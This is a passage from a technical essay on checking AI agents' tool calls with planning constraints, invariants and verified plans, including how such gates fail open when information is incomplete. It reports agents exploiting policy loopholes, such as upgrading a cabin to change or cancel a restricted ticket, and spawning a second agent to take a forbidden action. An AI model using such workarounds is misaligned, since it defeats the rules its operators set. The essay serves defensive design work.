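A call to delete(f) does not change backups, so for this tool the check amounts to the precondition backed_up(f), which the cleanup schema already lists by hand as an authorization condition. A second constraint, dont-disturb(¬shared(f) ∨ file(f)), yields the schema's other authorization condition, not shared(f). The designer can thus derive both conditions from statements about outcomes, and the same statements will cover future tools, provided their effect lists are correct.

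Each call to violation takes O(ec) time, where e is the number of facts that the action's effects change and c is the number of facts in the condition, counting repetitions, once it is written as an "and" of "or" clauses. For delete(f) and the backup constraint, e is 1 and c is 2, so the function makes two comparisons, however many files are on the disk. Rewriting a complicated condition in that form can make it much longer, but short rules like this one are already in that form.

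### Four responses to a threatened violation

Weld and Etzioni designed their constraints for a planner rather than a permission gate. When an action could violate a constraint, their planner has four possible responses: disavow, confront, evade and refuse.

Suppose the planner considers a tool, empty_trash, with a conditional effect: for every file f, if f is in the trash, f is deleted. The file draft is in the trash and has no backup. The planner can confront the threat by preventing the effect, here by moving draft out of the trash first. Or it can evade the threat by letting the effect occur but keeping the condition true in another way, here by backing up draft first. If neither works, the planner refuses to add the action and looks for another way to reach the goal. If there is none, the agent turns down the user's request, because dont-disturb constraints override direct orders.

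In Weld and Etzioni's example, the planner considers deleting paper.tex with the UNIX command rm. It cannot confront the threat, because rm deletes the file unconditionally. It has to archive the file first or not delete it.

A planner disavows a threat when it dismisses the threat because the effect was already true in the initial state. Weld and Etzioni's wording of this test is too lenient for conditions that contain an "or". Suppose a file exists at the start only as a backup. The agent copies it back to the disk, erases the backup, which is allowed because the file is now on the disk, and then deletes the file. The planner may disavow the threat because the effect ¬file(f) was true at the start, even though the last copy is gone and the plan violates the formal definition. A safe test would check whether the whole condition was already false for that file at the start.

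A gate does not choose actions, so it can only disavow a threat or refuse the action. But if its error message includes the expression from the violation function, the model can use that expression to confront or evade the threat.

The responses themselves take little computation. Refusing takes constant time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state. Their effect on the planner's search is harder to predict. Each refusal removes an option, which can speed up the search, but it can also force the planner to search much deeper or keep it from halting.

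A gate avoids this search but checks only the next call. The cleanup agent could fill the backup drive with copies of junk without any single call breaking the constraint, and then be unable to free more disk space without losing a file. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) built planners that learn during the search which states inevitably lead to a forbidden condition. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than discarding only the states in which the condition already held.

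### Conditions the agent may break and repair

Some conditions may lapse for a while if the agent repairs them. To search old mail, an agent has to uncompress the mail files, and the user only wants them compressed again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni express this as restore(compressed(f)). For a user's goal G and a sequence of n actions, the definition requires for every substitution θ that

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

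Only the final state Wₙ counts. The last alternative exempts any instance of the condition that the goal rules out, as when the user asks for one mail file to be left uncompressed. The goal therefore takes priority over restore, while dont-disturb takes priority over the goal. Weld and Etzioni also want the goal to prevail when the only way to reach it happens to leave a condition unrestored. Their definition does not exempt that case, but their procedure allows it.

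The planner first finds a plan for the goal that respects every dont-disturb constraint but ignores restore conditions. It then uses the violation function to find each instance of a restore condition that the plan's actions break, and adds a cleanup goal for every one that was true at the start. If it finds no way to achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and tries the next. Cleanup actions can also break restore conditions, as when crumbs from a countertop fall on a clean floor, so the planner runs the same test on them.

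This can fail even when a tidy plan exists. Suppose two actions would each achieve the goal, but only one leaves a mess that nothing can clean up. The first phase may pick that one because it does not check for tidiness, and the second phase does not revisit the choice. Revisiting it might require the planner to search every way of achieving the goal. Weld and Etzioni did not run into the problem in the cases they investigated, which they attribute partly to most actions in software and kitchens having an inverse, as compressing a file does.

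Cleaning up is something the agent must do, so a gate can only run the test when the agent declares the task finished, as with the unconfirmed payments. The gate can then return a list of what still needs repair. But it must eventually let the agent finish, because some messes cannot be cleaned up and the goal takes priority over cleanup.

### Constraints and utility functions

An agent could instead use a utility function, which ranks states of the world from worse to better and so can express trade-offs, such as losing one unimportant file to save ten important ones. Under dont-disturb, no benefit can justify a violation. The backup constraint protects even unsaved junk, so a designer who wants the agent to clear junk must limit the constraint to the kinds of file that matter.

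Weld and Etzioni accepted this loss to make planning easier. A planner with constraints can stop at the first plan that achieves the goal and breaks no rule, while one with a utility function has to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining all of them. Constraints also suit a gate better, because it receives one proposed call at a time, without the alternatives to compare it against.

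In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) measured how much longer it takes to solve STRIPS problems when the planner also minimizes side effects. One of their methods minimizes the number of facts that differ between the initial and final states, apart from those the goal requires. This method doesn't need a list of conditions to protect, but it counts all changes equally. In one test, a robot truck spreads oil wherever it drives, and the oil blocks the way for animals. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts besides the goal and made three of the animals' goals unreachable. The plan with the fewest changes altered 13 facts and still blocked all three goals. A plan that directly minimized the number of blocked goals blocked only one, but finding it took 38 seconds instead of half a second. Across their tests, avoiding side effects took at least ten times as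 long as ordinary planning.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) offers one compromise between the two approaches, which is to add to the state a running count of the dangers a plan has triggered. The plan is safe if the final count does not exceed a threshold. With a threshold of zero, any danger makes the plan unsafe, as with a strict constraint, while a higher threshold allows a few minor dangers. Some actions, such as cleaning up a spill, can lower the count.

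### Trajectory constraints in PDDL3

PDDL3, a version of the planning language PDDL from the mid-2000s, has both strict and weighted constraints. In *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, Gerevini and Long (2006) describe strict constraints as stating safety conditions or legal rules that are "not physical limitations" but that every valid plan must respect. Authorization conditions play the same role, but strict constraints apply to the whole sequence of states, or trajectory. Violating a weighted constraint, called a preference, adds its weight to the plan's total penalty but never makes the plan invalid. If three preferences have weights of 10, 5 and 1, a plan that violates the first and third has a penalty of 11, and one that violates the second and third has a penalty of 6, so the second plan ranks higher. A restore constraint resembles an unweighted preference about the final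 state.

Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, translate five types of strict constraint into ordinary preconditions and effects. One of their methods works as follows, where φ and ψ stand for conditions:

| Constraint | Meaning | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ holds in every state | A precondition on each action ensures that φ will hold afterwards |
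| at-most-once φ | φ holds during at most one unbroken stretch | A new fact records that φ has held, and a precondition keeps φ from returning after it has ended |
| sometime-before φ ψ | Before φ holds, ψ must have held in an earlier state | A new fact records that ψ has held, and φ cannot become true without it |
| sometime φ | φ holds in at least one state | A new fact records that φ has held, and the goal requires this fact |
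| sometime-after φ ψ | Whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later | A new fact records whether ψ is still due, and the goal requires that it is not |

A gate can enforce the first three types by blocking calls. The last two, like restore, can't be enforced until the end of the task.

The closest match to dont-disturb is "always", which gives delete(f) the same extra precondition for the backup condition but also applies to the initial state. If Gore's .plan file is readable at the start, the rule "all of Gore's files are always protected" is already broken, so no plan can satisfy it, and Mantenoglou and colleagues' translation reports that the problem is unsolvable. An agent under such a rule could not do anything on a disk where one old file already violates it, whereas an agent under dont-disturb could carry on.

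*SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses PDDL3 constraints as strict safety rules for robots whose plans come from small language models. A verifier checks a complete plan's format, preconditions, safety constraints and goal, in that order, and stops at the first failure. One constraint requires a worker to tighten nut 1 before nut 2. The verifier rejects a plan that tightens them in the opposite order, even if the plan satisfies every precondition and reaches the goal. Xu and colleagues kept only problems in which the constraint ruled out an otherwise valid plan but left another one possible. They trained the models using the verifier's results as a reward. On problems of this kind, models with 4 to 14 billion parameters reached success rates of 70.5% to 76.0%.

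A verifier can reject bad plans, but the planner still has to produce a good one. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system in which the model Qwen3-14B revises its plan after each rejection. Even with these revisions, the model solved only 25.0% of the tasks before it was trained on planning problems. After training, it solved 97.5%.

### Limits of the 1994 proposal

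Weld and Etzioni did not consider their constraints the right formalization of harm, and they listed several gaps. One is that some tasks legitimately use things up. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelet, so a ban on breaking eggs is too strict, but with no rule the agent might break far too many. They suggested another constraint, min-consume, that would make the agent use as little of a resource as possible. Finding the plan that uses the least may again require the planner to examine every plan. A fixed budget, such as the cap of three emails, is easier to enforce, but somebody has to choose the number.

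Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, whereas dont-disturb and restore cover only the agent's own actions. Weld and Etzioni considered adding a parameter specifying whose actions a constraint covers, so that an agent could prevent or repair damage by a particular person or by everyone. But they noted that the agent would not know what other people are trying to achieve, so it might undo changes they want or tidy up while they are still working. They also expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying, and warned that with incomplete information it might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

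The definition of dont-disturb assumes a static world, since it compares each state with the initial one regardless of who caused the difference. If a colleague deletes draft while the agent is working, the agent's sequence of calls violates the constraint even though none of them touched draft. The violation function avoids this false positive because it checks only the agent's own effects. But it offers no protection if the colleague erases a backup, the gate has no record of the erasure, and the agent then deletes the original.

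The assumption of complete information matters just as much, because the definition protects only what the initial theory entails. An instance whose truth is unknown at the start gets no protection. Weld and Etzioni named these two assumptions as the most important ones to weaken, and their group's planner XII dropped the assumption of complete information.

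## Proving in advance what a set of schemas allows

A gate checks one call at a time, so a harmful sequence can go unnoticed until somebody thinks of it or an agent happens to carry it out. Designers can search for such sequences before any agent runs, because the schemas and the initial state together determine every state that permitted calls can produce.

### Making the forbidden state the goal

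To test a set of schemas, the designer gives a planner the gate's schemas and initial state, and makes a forbidden state the goal. If the planner finds a plan, the gate would allow a sequence of calls that ends in the forbidden state. If a complete search finds no plan, no agent can reach that state through the gate, as long as the classical assumptions hold.

A real example comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers. Its airline does not allow flight changes on basic economy tickets, so the expected response to such a request is a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model first upgraded the cabin, which the policy lets every customer do, and then changed the flights.

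Two schemas capture these rules:

| Action schema | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| set_cabin(r, x, y) | cabin(r, x) | cabin(r, y) | cabin(r, x) |
| change_flights(r) | booked(r), not cabin(r, basic) | changed(r) | (empty) |

Suppose one customer bought reservation r1 in basic economy, and another bought r2 in economy and upgraded it to business class last week.

s₀ = {booked(r1), cabin(r1, basic), sold_basic(r1), booked(r2), cabin(r2, business)}

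The fact sold_basic(r) records the original fare, and neither schema changes it. The planner's goal is a state where both sold_basic(r) and changed(r) hold for some reservation r.

In s₀ the gate would block change_flights(r1) because r1 is in basic economy, but it would allow set_cabin(r1, basic, economy). After that call, the gate would also allow change_flights(r1), which adds changed(r1), so the planner has found a plan of two calls. A third call could return the ticket to basic economy.

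The search cannot determine whether the upgrade is a loophole. The benchmark scored it as a failure, while Anthropic called it legitimate. But the airline can now decide whether it is a loophole before a customer asks for the upgrade.

If the airline wants to close the route, it could put a new fact, moved(r), on the add list of set_cabin and require not moved(r) for change_flights. The planner then finds no plan, because r1 can leave basic economy only through a call that adds moved(r1), and no call deletes that fact. But the record must now contain moved(r2) as well, so the customer who bought an economy ticket can't change flights either. To notice this, the designer needs a second search with a legitimate outcome, here changed(r2), as the goal. If that search finds no plan, the schemas block something they should allow.

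A better repair drops `moved(r)` and adds `not sold_basic(r)` to the preconditions of `change_flights`. The planner then reaches `changed(r2)` in one call. It also checks all 18 reachable states (three cabins for r1, three for r2, and r2's flights changed or unchanged) and finds none where `changed(r1)` is true.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, search for both forbidden and useful runs under policies whose permissions an agent can use up. If their analyzer finds neither within the chosen length, it labels the policy vacuous instead of safe. In one of their examples, widening a permission breaks a legitimate workflow and allows a forbidden one. A task may delete objects A and B once each. The first permission covers B and the second covers A, and each call uses up the first permission that fits. Somebody then widens the first permission to cover A as well. If the agent now deletes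 A before B, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A again.

### Inductive invariants

Every further basic economy ticket triples the number of reachable states, since it can be in any of three cabins. An inductive invariant makes it unnecessary to visit them. It is a condition I that meets three requirements:

- I holds in the initial state.
- Whenever I holds and the gate allows a call, I still holds after the call.
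- I rules out the forbidden state.

The invariant I holds at the start and every permitted call preserves it, so it holds after any sequence of permitted calls and the forbidden state never occurs.

For the repaired airline, a suitable invariant is "no reservation has both sold_basic and changed". It holds in s₀. The schema for set_cabin affects neither fact, and change_flights(r) adds changed(r) only if sold_basic(r) is false. The proof requires checking each schema only once and covers any number of reservations. Weld and Etzioni's violation function can perform these checks if the designer applies it once to each schema.

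Finding an invariant can be harder than checking one. Under the first repair, with moved(r), the same condition is true in every reachable state, yet it is not inductive. In a state where r1 has the fact sold_basic(r1), is now in economy, and has no moved(r1) entry, the condition holds, but the gate would allow change_flights(r1), which breaks it. No sequence of calls leads to that state, but the condition alone does not exclude it. The designer has to add a second condition, that every ticket that was sold as basic economy and has no moved entry is still in basic economy. Together the two conditions are inductive. A failed attempt at an invariant therefore doesn't prove that a policy is unsafe, whereas a plan that reaches a forbidden state does.

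Shivakumar and colleagues use the same kind of induction to check revisions of a policy. Their program proposes a relation between the usage counters under the old and the new permissions. The proof assistant Lean then checks that the relation holds at the start and still holds after every possible step. If it does, every sequence of calls that worked before still works. Of 51 test revisions they wrote, the checks certified all 21 that kept the old workflows and none of the 30 that broke one. Checking a revision takes about a tenth of a second, while their exhaustive search slows down quickly as the permitted length grows. A revision that keeps old workflows can still be unsafe. One that raised a quota for sending a report passed the check but also let the agent send the report twice.

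### How hard the search can be

The shortest plan may pass through a large share of the 2ⁿ states that n ground facts allow. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with input size, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

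Reachability can be checked with little memory. To find out whether state S₂ is reachable from S₁ in at most N steps, a procedure can try every possible halfway state S₃ and check each half the same way, with a limit of N/2 steps. Each level halves N, and N never needs to exceed 2ⁿ, so the procedure has to store only about n states at once. But it may try all 2ⁿ halfway states at every level, which can take a very long time.

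Keeping the schemas short doesn't help much. Bylander showed that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions, neither negated, and at most two effects. The schema for single-use payment approvals, with one precondition and two effects, is within those limits.

The problem becomes easy if no precondition contains a "not" and no action deletes anything. The checker can then apply every call it can until no new facts appear, which takes at most n rounds. Few useful policies look like this, since budgets and single-use approvals depend on deletion. But a designer can still run this check on other policies by ignoring their delete lists and "not" conditions. Ignoring them can only make more calls possible, so if a forbidden combination of facts is unreachable in the simplified version, it is also unreachable under the real schemas. If the combination is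 reachable in the simplified version, the alarm may be false, as it would be for the repaired airline, whose protection is a "not" condition.

These costs assume a fully known initial state, and they rise further without one.

### Agents that create files, accounts or other agents

The count of n facts also assumes that every object exists from the start. An agent that creates files, accounts or further agents adds new names and new facts as it works. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) made the consequences clear in *Protection in Operating Systems*, where they studied a similar question about access rights.

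The model represents a computer system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a process, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command changes the table by first testing whether certain rights are present, then entering or deleting rights, or creating or destroying subjects and objects. For example, the command that lets a friend read an owner's file requires the right "own" in the owner's cell for that file and enters "read" in the friend's. Written as an action schema, this command has one precondition and one fact on its add list.

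A starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that lacked it. Owners can always share their own files, so Harrison and colleagues suggest removing trusted subjects from the table before checking its safety. The check is again a search for a forbidden state, but they proved that no algorithm can decide safety for every system.

The proof builds a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape, out of access rights. A chain of subjects, each owning the next, represents the tape. A subject's rights to itself encode the symbol in its cell, and one subject also holds a right that encodes the machine's current state. The commands rewrite these rights according to the machine's rules. When the machine moves past the end of the tape, a command creates another subject. A particular right appears only if the machine reaches its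 final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether it will.

Commands that create subjects or objects supply the unlimited tape. Harrison and colleagues found that without these commands, the question is complete for polynomial space, just like plan existence. Similarly, Bylander reports that Erol and colleagues found a richer planning language to be undecidable only if it has infinitely many constants (names of objects).

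Despite the theorem, it is still possible to prove a particular system safe or to find an algorithm for a restricted class of systems. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems whose commands each make a single change. That class is too narrow for most purposes, because creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a faulty assumption in the proof of how hard it is to decide safety for these single-change systems. Sandhu (1992), in *The Typed Access Matrix Model*, wrote that most policies of practical interest fall into the undecidable cases. But the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also from 1976, for which the time needed to decide safety grows linearly with the system's size.

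The most troublesome new object an AI agent can create is another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent without a permission can configure and launch a second agent to take the forbidden action for it. Suppose a tool spawn(a, b) lets agent a create agent b, and every new agent receives a standard set of rights that includes deleting files. An agent that is not allowed to delete files can then create one that is allowed to, and both the creation and the deletion pass their checks.

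A designer can cap the number of new agents with a fixed supply of slots, like the budget of three emails. This makes the search finite again, though it may still be too slow. A designer can sometimes avoid the cap by proving an invariant. For example, spawn might give a new agent no rights, and a second tool might pass a right w from agent a to agent b only if a holds w. If no agent holds w at the start, none ever will, because each new holder needs an earlier one. This proof covers any number of agents, but no algorithm can find such a proof for every set of schemas.

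Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that the undecidability also applies to agents that can run arbitrary programs. No algorithm can predict, for every agent and input, whether the agent will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. A list of approved tools does not help if it contains an interpreter, because the dangerous program can be passed to the interpreter as data. The title is stronger than the theorems, which prove that every certification method misses some safe agents. Some methods could still certify many others. A gate avoids the problem if all its tools have fixed effect lists over a fixed set of objects, but not if it includes an unrestricted shell. Franco and Gershenson also warn that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so a search should include the schemas of all agents that share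 a state.

### Verifying a single plan

Checking one plan is much easier than checking every sequence that the schemas allow. For a fixed list of k calls, a checker applies the update rule k times and tests the preconditions along the way. But most agents need branching plans because they don't know in advance what their tools will return. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that has a language model write a branching plan, verifies the plan before the first tool call, and then monitors the agent as it works.

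Every tool has a contract, with a precondition on its arguments and a postcondition on its result. A payment tool might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. Each contract covers a single call, regardless of earlier ones. Rules about several calls are written separately as policy specifications. These are logical formulas over the trace, which is the list of all calls with their arguments and results. For example, one formula allows a reservation to be cancelled only if an earlier call has confirmed that the customer has not yet flown any part of it. A language model drafts the contracts and formulas, and people then correct them.

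The plan is a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges are tool calls. Each edge has a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that decides whether the agent may take it. One example plan looks up a reservation, computes the hours since booking, and cancels if the result is at most 24. Otherwise it ends without cancelling. This plan is wrong because it never checks whether any of the flights have already been flown. Plans can also call verified sub-plans for standard procedures, as if they were tools.

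**Symbolic state.** At each stage s, a formula Σ(s) describes all values that the plan's variables could have there. An edge with guard g passes on

δ(Σ(s) ∧ g),

where δ adds whatever the call's postcondition guarantees. If several edges lead to the same stage, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". In the example, Σ at the cancelling stage includes hours ≤ 24, because the plan can get there only through that guard.

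**Checks in Dafny.** Soteria passes three kinds of check to Dafny, an automated program verifier:

- Before each call to a tool with precondition P, Σ(s) ∧ g must imply P.
- Every stage must be reachable, and Σ(s) must imply that at least one outgoing guard is true, so the plan can't get stuck.
- At every end point, all policy specifications must hold for every path that leads there. For this, the verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path.

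The example fails the last check because the log contains a cancellation but no earlier check for flown flights. Soteria returns the error to the model, which can revise the plan up to eight times. If errors remain, the system continues with the best partly verified plan.

A verifier that has the whole plan can also check that it includes required follow-up actions, which a gate cannot enforce. One specification requires the agent to read back every file it writes, and Dafny can confirm that every path through the plan does so, though plans may not contain loops.

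The agent may depart from its plan, so a monitor adds each proposed call to the trace and blocks it if a precondition or specification would fail. After each call, the monitor checks the postcondition and stops the run if it doesn't hold, because the proof assumed it would. The agent sees the remaining plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. If a call is blocked, the agent can look for another branch in the flowchart, and if there is none, it has to work out its own way forward. A stricter mode allows only the calls in a fully verified plan.

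He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks: airline and retail service from τ²-bench, and file and document work from Toolathlon. Soteria had no violations of the specifications in any task, a conformance of 100%. The four baselines, which were an agent without a guardrail and three existing guardrails, reached at most 93%. A task counts as a success if the agent completes it without a violation. The table gives the success rate of the best baseline, followed by Soteria's:

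| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. Part of the largest gain comes from getting the agent to act at all. Without a guardrail, Opus made the expected change in only 57% of the retail tasks that needed one, often handing the customer to a human instead. With a plan, it made the change in all of them.

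On Toolathlon, Soteria's advantage depends on counting violations as failures. Opus completed 30.2% of tasks without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. The gain for GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks is also uncertain. In five repeated runs with only three revisions per plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% and the rule-based monitor AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Planning is also expensive in conversations because Soteria makes a new plan at each turn. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost about 12 cents instead of 3.

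The perfect conformance comes from the monitor. When He and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini verified plans but no monitor, conformance on the airline tasks was 80%. Adding the monitor raised conformance to 100% and the success rate from 50% to 60%.

Conformance here means conformance to the 98 formulas in the written specifications, some of which He and colleagues corrected or added while auditing the results. In one run without a guardrail, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. He and colleagues call the upgrade "an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit". Yet their published formulas appear to permit it with one extra step, because they allow a cancellation if any earlier lookup of the reservation returned business class. An agent could upgrade the ticket, look it up again, confirm that the customer has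 not flown, and cancel without violating any formula. A search for the forbidden state would find this sequence, provided that someone had recorded the original fare.

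## How the check fails when the initial state is not fully known

Every guarantee so far assumes a recorded state that contains all the true facts of the kinds in use. A deployed agent rarely starts with one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) lists knowledge of the environment as "initially unknown" both in research settings and on real computers. The cleanup agent can list the files in a folder, but it typically cannot see:

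- backups on a drive or service that it has no access to
- who else uses a file
- whether a job scheduled for tonight will read the file
- what rights other users have
- whether a database is the live one or a test copy

Moving the check outside the model does not supply these facts. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that query the database just before each write. Their information is fresh, but it is limited to what the agent could also read. Other gates use even less information. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers a gate that intercepts tool calls and checks them against written policies (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, these policies can refer to the caller's identity and the call's arguments, but not to the state of the world. Such a check could take into account whether a file is shared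 only if the model supplied that fact as an argument.

### Possible states

The possible states are all those consistent with the available information. Suppose the person who set up the cleanup agent listed the three files and their backups but never checked which files were shared. Each of the facts shared(notes), shared(draft) and shared(budget) may then be true or false, which gives 2³ = 8 possible states. In general, u unknown facts allow up to 2ᵘ possible states.

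The closed-world assumption picks one of the eight states, the one in which no file is shared. But budget is actually shared, so the gate checks calls against the wrong state. The assumption can also pick an impossible state. If a colleague mentions that at least one of the three files is shared, without saying which, seven possible states remain. A plain set of facts cannot express "at least one of these", so the recorded state is still the one in which no file is shared, which the colleague has ruled out.

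A gate that allowed a call only when its precondition was true in every possible state would never wrongly allow one for lack of information, because the actual state is one of the possible ones. An ordinary gate tests only a single state, and whether that is dangerous depends on how the precondition is worded.

### The sign of the precondition

Let s be the recorded state and w the set of all facts that are true in the world. Suppose everything on record is true but some true facts are missing, so that s ⊆ w. (Facts that are on record but false are a separate problem.)

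A positive precondition requires some fact p to be in the recorded state s. If p is in s, it is also in the actual state w, so the precondition never passes when p is false, but it can fail when p is true and nobody recorded it.

A negative precondition requires a fact p to be absent from the recorded state s. Because s may be incomplete, p can be missing from s but true in the actual world w, so the check can pass when it should fail. The opposite error cannot occur, because every fact recorded in s is true in w.

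The schema for delete(f) contains both kinds:

| Precondition | True fact missing from the record | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| backed_up(f) | f has a backup | Block | Junk stays on the disk |
| not shared(f) | A colleague uses f | Allow | The colleague loses the file |

If nobody recorded shared(budget), the call delete(budget) therefore meets all three preconditions, and the gate runs the tool.

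A gate fails closed if it blocks a call when it cannot decide a precondition, and fails open if it allows the call. Under the closed-world assumption, the same gate does both, because it treats unknown facts as false. It blocks the call if the precondition requires the unknown fact, and allows it if the precondition puts a "not" in front of that fact, a wording the schema's writer may have chosen for style. Wrongly allowed calls are also harder to notice, because they report success, while wrongly blocked calls produce an error message that somebody may complain about.

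Most rules about the hidden facts listed above are naturally written as negatives: nobody else uses the file, no job is waiting for it, no outsider can read the folder. Sometimes a positive wording is just as easy. For a tool that wipes a database, the precondition test(db) blocks the call if nobody recorded what the database is for, whereas not live(db) allows it.

If every precondition in every schema is positive, Lifschitz's theorem still holds when the record is incomplete. A call that passes in the record s would also pass in the true state w, because every fact in s is also in w. The call then removes and adds the same facts in both, so the new record is still a subset of the new true state, and the same argument applies to the next call. The record therefore never comes to contain a false fact, though it may stay incomplete forever.

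### The same effect in access-control languages

*Towards Reasonability Properties for Access-Control Policy Languages* (Tschantz and Krishnamurthi, 2006) proposed comparing policy languages partly by how policy decisions change when a request contains more information. If a check uses only positive preconditions, adding true facts can make it permit an action it had blocked, but never block one it had permitted.

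Widely used languages do not have this restriction. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* states that if a request to the company's cloud services lacks the value a condition refers to, a condition that requires a match is false, and one that requires a mismatch is true. A permission for everyone whose department is not "contractors" therefore covers a request that names no department.

Missing information has the opposite effect in a prohibition, because the prohibition acts as a "not". One of AWS's example policies denies copying stored data if the request is marked as unencrypted. If the request has no encryption marking at all, the condition does not match and the prohibition does not apply, so any other policy that permits copying lets the request through.

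Cedar, the language of AWS's agent gate, allows a request only if some "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. According to Cedar's security guide, Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error, and reading a missing attribute is an error. Disabling a "permit" rule this way is safe, but a missing attribute can also disable a "forbid" rule, and Cedar may then allow a request that the rule was meant to block.

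The blog One Cloud Please describes a Cedar rule that forbids connections to an administrators' endpoint unless the attribute viaAdminNetwork is true. For connections from other networks, the system omits the attribute instead of setting it to false. The rule then produces an error, so Cedar ignores it and the connection is allowed. Cedar's validator can find rules that read an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. With that check added, the rule would block the connection.

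### Requiring a confirmation

The obvious repair for delete(f) is to replace not shared(f) with a positive precondition, confirmed_unshared(f). If nobody has checked who uses the file budget, the confirmation is missing and the gate blocks the deletion. This works, but the difficulty is now in obtaining the confirmation.

The new schema can require a much larger record. On the disk with 100,000 files, the old schema needed entries only for the 20 shared files. The new one needs confirmation that each of the other 99,980 is not shared before the agent can delete everything it should be able to, and without any confirmations the agent can delete nothing. The same repair takes little work for a handful of databases, since somebody can label each one as a test system.

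A person or a tool also has to produce the confirmations. Suppose a tool looks up a file's sharing settings and adds confirmed_unshared(f) if they list no one. The tool then makes the closed-world assumption instead of the gate, and the fact it adds is false whenever a colleague can reach the file by a route that the settings do not list. If the model could add the fact just by asserting it, the precondition would check only that the model had asserted it.

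Finally, every tool that shares a file must now have confirmed_unshared(f) on its delete list. If one tool's schema omits it, delete(f) can pass even for a file recorded as shared, because the precondition no longer tests shared(f). Keeping the old precondition alongside the new one closes this gap.

The gate should fail closed when it cannot decide an authorization condition, because no later error will stop the call. It can let an undecided executability condition pass, because the tool usually just returns an error if the condition is false. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this for conditions such as whether a file or software module exists. It found false assumptions in 9,595 of 120,801 calls by coding agents.

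### Objects that nobody has recorded

Some tools act on many objects at once. Suppose remove_dir(d) deletes a folder and everything in it, and its precondition is that no other process uses any file in d. Classical planners replace a condition on every object with its universal base, which applies the condition to each known object and joins the results with "and". *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) gives the example of printing every file in a folder that contains a.dvi and b.dvi, where the goal becomes printed(a.dvi) ∧ printed(b.dvi). The two goals are equivalent only if the planner's list of files in the folder is complete, which is not guaranteed without the closed-world assumption.

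The gate tests the precondition against each recorded process, so it does not test any process missing from the record. If the record contains no processes, there is nothing to test and the precondition counts as true. A gate with no information about running processes would therefore let the agent remove any folder.

A universal condition can fail open even when it contains no visible "not". Suppose remove_dir(d) requires that every file in d has a backup. This means that for every f, either f is not in d or f has a backup, so the "not" applies to whether f is in the folder. Suppose the record lists two files in the folder, notes and budget, both with backups. The folder also contains thesis, which has no backup and is missing from the record. The gate checks only the two listed files, both pass, and thesis is lost. The gate would have blocked the call if a listed file had no backup entry,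 but it does not check files that are missing from the record.

Requiring a confirmation for each file does not help, because the gate would require confirmations only for the files it has on record. It would need a guarantee that its list of files is complete. Conditions that use "some" instead of "every" fail safely when records are missing. If at least one administrator must have approved a call, an unrecorded approval can only make the gate block the call.

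Unrecorded objects also remove the limit on the number of possible states. Three files that may or may not be shared give eight possible states, but a folder whose contents nobody has listed could contain any number of files.

### How dont-disturb fails, and a repair

The constraint dont-disturb(C) was meant to protect conditions that no schema mentions. With incomplete information, it protects least where the agent knows least. Weld and Etzioni assumed complete information, so their paper does not contain the following argument, but it can be derived from their 1994 definition. For every instance Cθ of the protected condition and every step j, that definition requires:

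if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

Take the constraint backed_up(f) ∨ file(f) and a folder that the agent has never listed. A file called thesis may or may not be in it. The possible initial states fall into four groups:

| Initial state of thesis | Condition at the start | Condition after remove_dir |
|---|---|---|
| On the disk, no backup | True | False |
| On the disk, with a backup | True | True |
| Only in the backup | True | True |
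| Neither | False | False |

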